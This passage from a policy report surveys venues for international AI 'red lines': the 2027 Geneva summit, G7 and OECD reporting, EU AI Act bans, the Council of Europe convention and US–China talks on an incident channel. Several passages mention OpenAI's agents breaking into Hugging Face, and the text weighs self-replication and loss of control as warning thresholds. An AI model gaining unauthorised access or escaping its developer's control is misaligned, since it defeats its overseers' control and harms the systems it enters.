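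Drift does not fully explain the record. The companies' promise went through the same change of host, and twelve companies kept at least part of it. More than half of the frameworks the scientific report counted appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. The companies had promised a specific document, and METR published the names of those that had not produced one. The ministers had stated only an ambition to develop proposals, which was hard to check. Pressure from regulators and customers probably also helped, so a well-written promise may not have been enough by itself.

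Summits work well for settling wording and obtaining commitments from companies, but poorly for a red line that needs enforcement. A sponsor who uses a summit should make sure the text states what each signatory will produce, by what date, and who will report on whether it did. The sponsor should also have a second forum ready to take up the wording in case the next host isn't interested.

### When an advocate has to act

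The Swiss preparations show how early a host makes its main choices. The government first said in June 2025, two years before the summit, that it wanted to host, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials still described the format, date and scope as open in spring 2026. By 12 August, the government had chosen the theme and priorities, so an advocate who waited for the official announcement had missed the best chance to influence them.

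| Stage | Geneva summit | What an advocate can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Government offers to host | June 2025 to February 2026 | Whether it sees safety as a reason to host |
| Scope is open | Spring to August 2026 | Theme and priorities |
| Consultations and drafting | August 2026 to spring 2027 | Wording, side agreements, choice of speakers |
| Governments clear the text | Probably the final weeks before 21 June 2027 | Which governments sign |

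Drafting is the stage open now. If Switzerland follows the French pattern, proposed wording will probably have to reach Swiss officials and a few friendly delegations by early spring. A proposal needs to be short enough to fit into a declaration. The Seoul ministers' two groups of dangerous capabilities could serve as agreed language, although the current US administration might disown a statement its predecessor endorsed.

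### Preparations for Geneva

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The office says the plan leaves room for new developments. A red line would fit under the second priority, although "use" does not quite describe a limit on what companies may build.

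Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the preparations as the government's delegate. The department responsible for communications leads the work, together with the foreign and economic ministries. Sponsors may contribute money, but the government says this will not affect the agenda or the political outcome.

Outside groups can take part through the "Road to Geneva", a programme of consultations and events before the summit. They can also organise their own events. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, was an approved conference on 10 November about how countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI. A campaign could hold a similar event to test a draft threshold with delegates.

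Some Swiss advocates are already pressing for a stronger agenda. Daniel Stauffacher, founder of the ICT4Peace Foundation, argued in the Swiss press this autumn that Switzerland should take up the extreme risks of AI. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in mid-September, a month after the government set its priorities, and another in *Le Temps* that cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

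The Swiss also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). This goal is a better opening for red lines than the summit's theme, because the series has lacked a way to carry promises from one host to the next. An advocate could ask Switzerland to publish what has happened with each earlier commitment, starting with the Seoul thresholds, and to have the institute network report on these commitments at every summit.

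Swissinfo reported from New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. If it follows the Swiss timetable, it would settle its priorities about ten months before the summit, so a campaign that wants thresholds on that agenda should approach Emirati officials before the Geneva meeting.

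## The G7 and other limited-membership groups

The G7 changes hosts every year, as the AI summits do, but its members stay the same and their officials meet throughout the year. The United States is a member but China is not. Several other groups also limit their membership, and one of them, the EU, has adopted binding bans on certain uses of AI.

### How the G7 produces a text

The G7 has no founding treaty and takes no votes. One member presides for a calendar year, sets the priorities and runs the negotiations. Finance, digital and other ministers meet during the year and adopt their own declarations. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the summit texts. Every member has to accept the result. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, the leaders adopted nine statements, which the French president described as "all unanimous" in *G7 – Press conference by M. Emmanuel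 Macron* (2026).

A proposal that reaches the G7 digital ministers' officials in winter can be in a leaders' text by summer. For example, the ministers adopted the *Common Set of Principles Defining a Safer and More Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026) on 29 May. Less than three weeks later, the leaders welcomed the principles and asked the ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The ministers discussed the subject again at an online meeting on 20 October.

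The October meeting also produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier models, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail. France, as chair, named loss of control among the risks. The ministers' joint declaration in May (G7, 2026) had mentioned only misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two meetings, which may explain the stronger wording. That wording may also have been easier to include in a chair's statement than in a joint one.

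The ministers also discussed, but did not set up, a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs if a frontier model caused a sudden crisis. Whether the idea survives depends largely on the United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027. A campaign that wants the G7 to discuss red lines next year will need the White House to put them on the agenda, and a narrow ban will probably have a better chance than a general framework.

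### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's main work on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, began under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October, the members published a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should look for specific dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves or train other models. They should also not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights.

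This last provision resembles a red line, but each company decides for itself what counts as substantial. It is more useful as agreed language, because all seven governments accepted the wording on self-replication, including the United States, although under the previous administration.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the members asked the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich democracies, to design a way of monitoring the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested the resulting reporting framework, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and it opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* consists of questions based on the 11 actions, including questions about risk assessment, incident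 reporting and information sharing. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that only use AI. It also covers agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. More than 50 organisations promised to report, according to the OECD (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had promised to take part in the first round but were not among them.

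By 2 October, 31 organisations had published reports under the new version, compared with 19 in the first batch in April 2025, according to 春夏冬. Governments may learn little about dangerous capabilities from much of this growth, because the revision was mainly meant to attract smaller firms.

The reporting framework is voluntary, so a company that gives a vague answer or none at all risks little more than criticism. The OECD lists participating organisations but says that this is not an endorsement or certification. The framework could still help with limits on AI systems if its next revision included a question asking every frontier developer to state the capability at which it would stop development. Governments could then compare the companies' thresholds in one place, which the Seoul commitments did not provide for.

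The process also has a Friends Group of 69 countries and the EU, whose members support the process without taking part in G7 decisions. A sponsor looking for supporters at the UN could start with these governments.

### Évian, June 2026

The ministers praised the Hiroshima reporting framework in May, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders did not mention the process in any of their June texts. This shows that leaders may not repeat their ministers' praise, even three weeks later. The omission doesn't prove that a government objected, because none of the nine statements was about AI governance in general.

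France also invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders, a first for the G7. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of several smaller companies. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and analyze risks impartially, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said the consensus was "we need something".

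A dispute about access to frontier models overshadowed the discussion, and European governments that might have asked Washington to limit the models instead asked for permission to use them. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline. Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States to share its best AI with other democracies.

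G7 leaders have agreed on one prohibition. Their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) commits them to prohibiting the generation, manipulation and distribution of child sexual abuse material, and calls this ban a "non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the text. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the group's promises, counted 14 commitments in it.

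The leaders qualified the commitment by referring to national circumstances and legal frameworks. It applies to the material itself, so a developer could still release a model that makes such material easy to produce. But the Trump administration accepted this wording, which makes it a better source of agreed language than most UN texts. A sponsor who raises the same ban at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 can quote it to American diplomats.

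### Binding law in Europe

The EU has gone much further than the G7 because its members have given it the power to make law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. No single government could have vetoed them. Such a law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of 55% of the member governments, representing 65% of the EU's population.

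Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability to the same effect
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
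- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also cover foreign companies that sell in the EU. The bans are therefore enforceable red lines of the kind the Global Call for AI Red Lines wants worldwide.

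All eight are limits on use. The Act does not prohibit a model that can replicate itself or help build a biological weapon, although it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. It also excludes military, defence and national security purposes, so it would not stop a government from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.

In 2026, EU governments agreed to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. But the same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission must also review the list of banned practices every year. A campaign could use this review to propose a limit on systems, though any change to the list requires new legislation.

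The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, has produced the only international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. Ten parties signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, including the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The organisation's online treaty table shows which states have ratified. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and its signature does not oblige it to ratify.

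The convention is binding but gives governments wide discretion. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. Each state also decides whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them through other measures. These exemptions cover the most important cases for a limit on frontier models.

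The closest provision to a red line in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. A government can comply by making the assessment and deciding that neither is needed.

However, the Council of Europe has added a prohibition to an earlier convention. It opened a treaty on human rights and biomedicine for signature in April 1997, about six weeks after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. In January 1998 it opened a protocol that prohibits cloning human beings, which entered into force in 2001. A ban on one dangerous AI practice could take the same route, and non-European states could join. But Britain and Germany have never signed the biomedicine convention, so the cloning protocol doesn't bind them. A protocol on AI could also fail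 to bind the countries where companies build frontier models.

### China's organisation and America's supply-chain partnership

China and the United States have each built a group around themselves. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". Participants in their discussion noted that the organization had few African members and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The Chinese government also published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance.

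Pax Silica, which the US State Department coordinates, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, also joined Pax Silica at the summit.

One of its projects could help with verification. The State Department has offered funding for a platform that would certify the origin of chips and other goods and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The platform's purpose is commercial, but a state enforcing a limit on training very large models would need to know where the chips are, and a working system for tracking shipments would provide some of that information.

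| Group | Could plausibly adopt | Could not, or probably would not, adopt |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | A declaration against a specific misuse; common reporting by companies | A binding ban; anything the United States opposes |
| EU | Binding bans on products and uses in its market | Rules for military AI under the AI Act; duties for other governments |
| Council of Europe | A protocol banning a specific practice | Limits on national defence under the present convention |
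| World AI Cooperation Organization | Shared principles and training; perhaps a limit that China proposes | Duties for American developers |
| Pax Silica | Conditions for trade in chips; shipment tracking | General limits on frontier models under the current US administration |

A red line from the Chinese organisation would be useful if China agreed to apply it to its own developers, who have most of the frontier capacity among the organisation's members. The same is true of Pax Silica and the United States. Neither government has used its group in this way, and a ban adopted by either group would probably look to the other side like an attempt to slow a competitor.

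### Middle powers going first

Middle powers are countries with economic and diplomatic weight but without the frontier AI capacity of the United States or China. In September 2026, several of their leaders began to coordinate. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, to ask him to join the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, and that Carney accepted within ten minutes. Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

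The appeal's supporters include Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported it because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

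Macron's initial plan, announced after Évian, was for a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, partly to keep them away from authoritarian regimes. The Paris declaration of 9 November went beyond democracies, since Bahrain was among the first to sign it. Five of the nine governments that signed had also backed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

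The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the day of the meeting, and the Dutch list added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone a day later. The Canadian version also leaves verification out of the urgent priorities, where the Élysée and Government.nl versions include it. Anyone reusing the text should check which version a government accepted.

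Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but the United States did not sign. CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call, complained that the text was too weak. Even some signatories may not want a common rule. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

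So the middle powers have not yet been the first to adopt limits. They have agreed on evaluation and on exploring institutions, which requires little of them. To form a club with a red line, they would have to write a ban into their own laws, apply it to any model offered in their markets, and give other countries a reason to join.

### What would bring others in

Market access is the obvious incentive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies around the world follow EU rules to keep selling in the EU, and sometimes apply those rules in other markets too. But this changes how companies behave without requiring their governments to join anything.

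To attract governments, a club usually has to put outsiders at a disadvantage. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He found that without penalties for outsiders, countries would not sustain a large coalition that made deep cuts in emissions, because each could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. In his model, a fairly small tariff on imports from non-members was enough to sustain such a coalition. The problem is similar for AI, where a country that ignored a red line would still benefit from its neighbours' caution.

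The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer used both penalties and rewards. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every UN member did. This is an encouraging precedent for a club, but the protocol included two of the largest producers, the United States and the European Community, from the start, while a middle-power club on AI would begin without the largest AI developers.

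It would also have less trade leverage. The members could close their markets to American models that failed a safety test, but their governments showed at Évian how much they want those models. A ban would hurt their own companies and cyber defences first. Macron countered that the United States needs customers too, and that nobody will buy AI that Washington might switch off at any moment. The EU's market is large enough to make this argument credible, especially if the EU acts together with Britain, Canada and Japan. If a smaller coalition closed its markets, companies would probably release their models elsewhere.

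Security guarantees have brought countries into arms control before. South Korea ratified the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1975, when it depended on the United States for its defence and was under US pressure to give up a weapons programme. Middle powers can't offer that kind of protection.

The nearest equivalent in AI is access to the best models for cyber defence, and the United States controls most of it. G7 leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies this access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. If the United States made a red line a condition of access, many governments would probably accept it quickly. But Washington would then write the rule, and China would have no reason to follow it.

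Whether a club hardens rival blocs depends a good deal on who may join. Existing groups are already split between the blocs, since no Western country has signed up to the Chinese organisation and China is not in Pax Silica. But middle powers don't treat every choice as exclusive. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and backed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal in September. China could join a club that admits any state that adopts the ban and allows the same checks, but not one open only to democracies, whatever terms it accepted.

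No group has yet tested whether governments will join a club that prohibits something. The Paris list grew by half in a day without any inducement, probably because signing required little. It would be a better test if the EU and a few other large markets adopted a single ban with a common method of checking compliance. They could then take the wording to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, during Britain's presidency in 2027.

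## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have been discussing the risks of AI since 2024. They have reached two understandings that resemble red lines, one on nuclear weapons and one on military operations, and have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Each government has mostly announced the results in its own words, so their accounts of what was agreed can differ.

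| Meeting | Reported result | Form | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Interest in further talks | Separate summaries | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of the two presidents' shared position | White House |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Press briefing in China; American television interviews | China formally; Trump and Bessent informally |
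| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and another exchange by November | Separate written statements | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Spoken remarks | Bessent and Trump |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping opened the way for official talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and a large American delegation flew to Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. In the more polite official summaries, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and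 constructive". But the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rule.

Observers disagree about why the talks failed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the technical experts the United States sent and the political and foreign policy officials China sent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both delegations lacked the necessary technical expertise. The mismatch may also have been smaller than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, since Geopolitechs lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants, although the foreign ministry led.

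Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Better-matched delegations would not remove that suspicion. A sponsor should therefore expect China to ask what the country that is behind would lose from a red line on frontier models.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. Agreement was therefore easy, but for the same reason the statement probably changed little in either country's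 plans.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though journalists sometimes describe it too broadly, for instance as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The UN resolution that the United States opposed in 2025 was broader. A drafter who wants American support should start from the Lima wording.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both governments had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

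Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but the White House did not issue a matching statement. In interviews that Geopolitechs reproduces, Trump said it was hard to put on guardrails while competing, but that he wanted some. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Stan (2026) noted four months later, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the two sides had signed nothing in Beijing.

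The talks moved faster in September. On the 20th, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, with chip export controls kept out of the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The meeting was mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence.

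Xi's visit to Washington ended five days later with a written result. The White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China included the dialogue and an incident channel in an eight-point list of outcomes but did not adopt the US name for the dialogue. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

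Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* noted that he did not commit the United States to limiting AI development.

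Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave his two versions of the rule on military decisions the next day. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had said in a Fox News interview that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out reasonable rules together, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

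VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding. In Xinhua's official account, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The plan could put the military understanding in writing, but neither government has said that it will.

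Even the broader of Bessent's versions leaves much unresolved. A human who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is "involved" in the decision and might satisfy the rule with little judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

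### The November round

The Washington statements promised another exchange by November. On 21 November UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that their teams were discussing the agenda and participants. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it. The round may have taken place quietly or been postponed. Either way, there is no basis for citing it as having produced an agreement.

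The two sides also count the meetings differently, which adds to the confusion. Chinese officials call the September talks in New York the first AI dialogue, leaving out Geneva, while Yeni Şafak reports that the US administration described the November talks as the first. Bessent had also said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A report that "the first round" has taken place could therefore refer to any of three meetings.

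The best places to look for a result are probably the US Treasury's announcements and the Chinese Commerce Ministry's regular briefings, where a spokesman described the September round four days after it took place. The US State Department and China's foreign ministry are probably less useful sources because they don't lead the talks.

### Who runs the talks

Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng for China. China's Commerce Ministry described them as the designated leads within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) relays an Axios report in which a senior American official said this made sense because Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, already handle most business with China.

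Scott Bessent and He Lifeng can both reach their leaders quickly. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. They also meet regularly about tariffs, so AI doesn't need a diplomatic process of its own. But neither man's department can test a frontier model, and Bessent has a small staff.

Few of the people who know how to evaluate models can make policy, and policymakers lack that expertise. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the most expert government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with companies and has no power over their release. The Department of Energy has run classified tests for nuclear risks since 2024. China has no single equivalent to CAISI. Its AI Safety and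 Development Association is a network of institutes, some of which test models. No Chinese ministry has both expertise in frontier risks and authority over other ministries.

The gap affects what the talks can produce. Trade negotiators can agree without an engineer's help that humans should control AI, but they need that help to set a threshold for a dangerous capability. Anyone sponsoring a limit on AI systems should therefore look at who attends the talks as well as who leads them. If CAISI and a Chinese testing laboratory take part, the talks are much better placed to discuss thresholds.

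Turnover among US officials is another problem. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April, four days after he started, and Trump replaced the White House cyber director in the autumn. On the Chinese side, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, attended the leaders' meetings in Washington and Shenzhen. Cai helps run the party commission above China's internet regulator, so his involvement could bring in agencies that He Lifeng does not direct. MacCarthy and Schonander worry that someone so senior would make the talks more political, unless both sides also send qualified experts.

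### How outsiders can reach them

Unlike the UN, the talks have no accreditation system or portal for submissions, so outsiders have to reach the officials who prepare the meetings or the people those officials consult.

On the American side, the main target is the Treasury, where a small staff may welcome a short, usable draft. CAISI is a better place to send evidence on thresholds and tests, and the State Department's arms control bureau is the natural contact for a rule on military AI. Members of Congress can ask officials in public what they agreed. Bessent gave his November speech at the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-governmental organisation. People who aren't invited to the talks can sometimes ask a question at events like this.

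Companies have easier access to senior officials than campaigns do. OpenAI's Sam Altman was among the executives expected at Xi's state dinner in Washington, according to Stan. A developer that supports a particular red line could raise it with those officials much sooner, though the developer also has an interest in where the line is drawn.

China's foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including the Tsinghua University institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs the national committee on AI governance. The Asia Society also recommends contact with Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety, and with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Andrew Yao, a signatory of the Global Call, backs the Chinese association of institutes. These people are approachable and take frontier risks seriously. But the ministry they mostly advise is not in charge of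 the dialogue, so it is worth asking them who briefs He Lifeng's team.

Direct contact between researchers has become harder. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends meeting online or in third countries, so that experts can attend without fearing trouble with travel or their employers. Xiao is deputy director of another Tsinghua centre, which is also a possible contact. Unofficial dialogues between the two countries' scientists are another channel.

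### What the incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it is still mostly a promise. The White House's announcement does not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify a message, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA what the two governments would still need in order to warn each other about AI incidents. Each would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

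Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but it would oblige companies to report more of their embarrassing failures to a foreign rival, and officials might start to ignore routine messages.

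Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments can't always tell which they are seeing. Xiao warns that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate, particularly when trust is low and time is short. A quick message saying that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control would help, if the other side believed it. Xiao would begin with designated contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later.

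The channel could help a campaign for red lines even though it prohibits nothing, because the two governments would have to write down what counts as a serious incident. If they defined unauthorised self-replication as a reason to send a warning, the sponsor of a ban could later propose the same definition. The definitions will be less useful to the campaign if they remain secret.

### Competing designs for the dialogue

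*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), proposes a permanent body that would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would supervise subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

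Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998 to help their forces avoid accidents at sea. They conclude from such arrangements that dialogue lasts when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a practical or strategic benefit.

The maritime agreement did not, however, prevent the crisis of April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and China held the crew for eleven days. China also suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not return until 2024. A similar body for AI could break down when the two sides most needed it. But the maritime talks did resume, and restarting talks with an agreed format and known participants is easier than setting up new ones, as the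 two years between the Geneva and New York talks suggest.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest arrangement in which technical officials would regularly share their methods for testing models and reducing specific risks, starting with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up in return. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country adopts safeguards because it finds them useful, without waiting for the other.

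MacCarthy and Schonander are replying to two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Triolo thinks the dialogue could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines might come eventually, but only after gradual cooperation has restored a minimum of trust. They cite the Lima statement as an example of an understanding that can emerge without formal commitments.

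Their approach fits the current relationship best and would close some of the expertise gap, but it is weaker for a campaign that wants a ban. Parallel action works when a safeguard requires little sacrifice or a country would want it anyway, as with human control over nuclear launches. A company that stops developing a profitable model loses business if its competitor continues, so its government will want to know that the other side has stopped too, and the two governments will have to negotiate. A sponsor could accept the technical exchange as a first stage, but should ask for a date on which the two sides will consider whether any of the risks they have studied calls for a limit.

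Liu Chong, a Chinese security researcher, objects to abstract red lines and argues for graded risk levels instead. His objection applies to Xi's formula that AI must stay under human control, because both leaders can endorse that principle yet disagree about whether a particular system has broken it. With graded levels, each level can have its own response. For example, a system's failed attempt to copy itself during a test might call for more safeguards, while a copy that reached outside computers would call for an immediate warning to the other government.

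Chinese officials can already build on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. According to the Asia Society, the framework grades risks and covers loss of control as well as cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. Risk grades would also suit the incident channel, which needs a threshold for notification.

The objection to Liu is that if no level of a scale leads to a prohibition, governments can keep moving a dangerous system up the scale without ever stopping it. They may also argue as much about the levels as they would about a single line. But a scale can include a red line if systems at the highest level are banned. A sponsor approaching Chinese officials should probably present a red line this way, with a test for each level.

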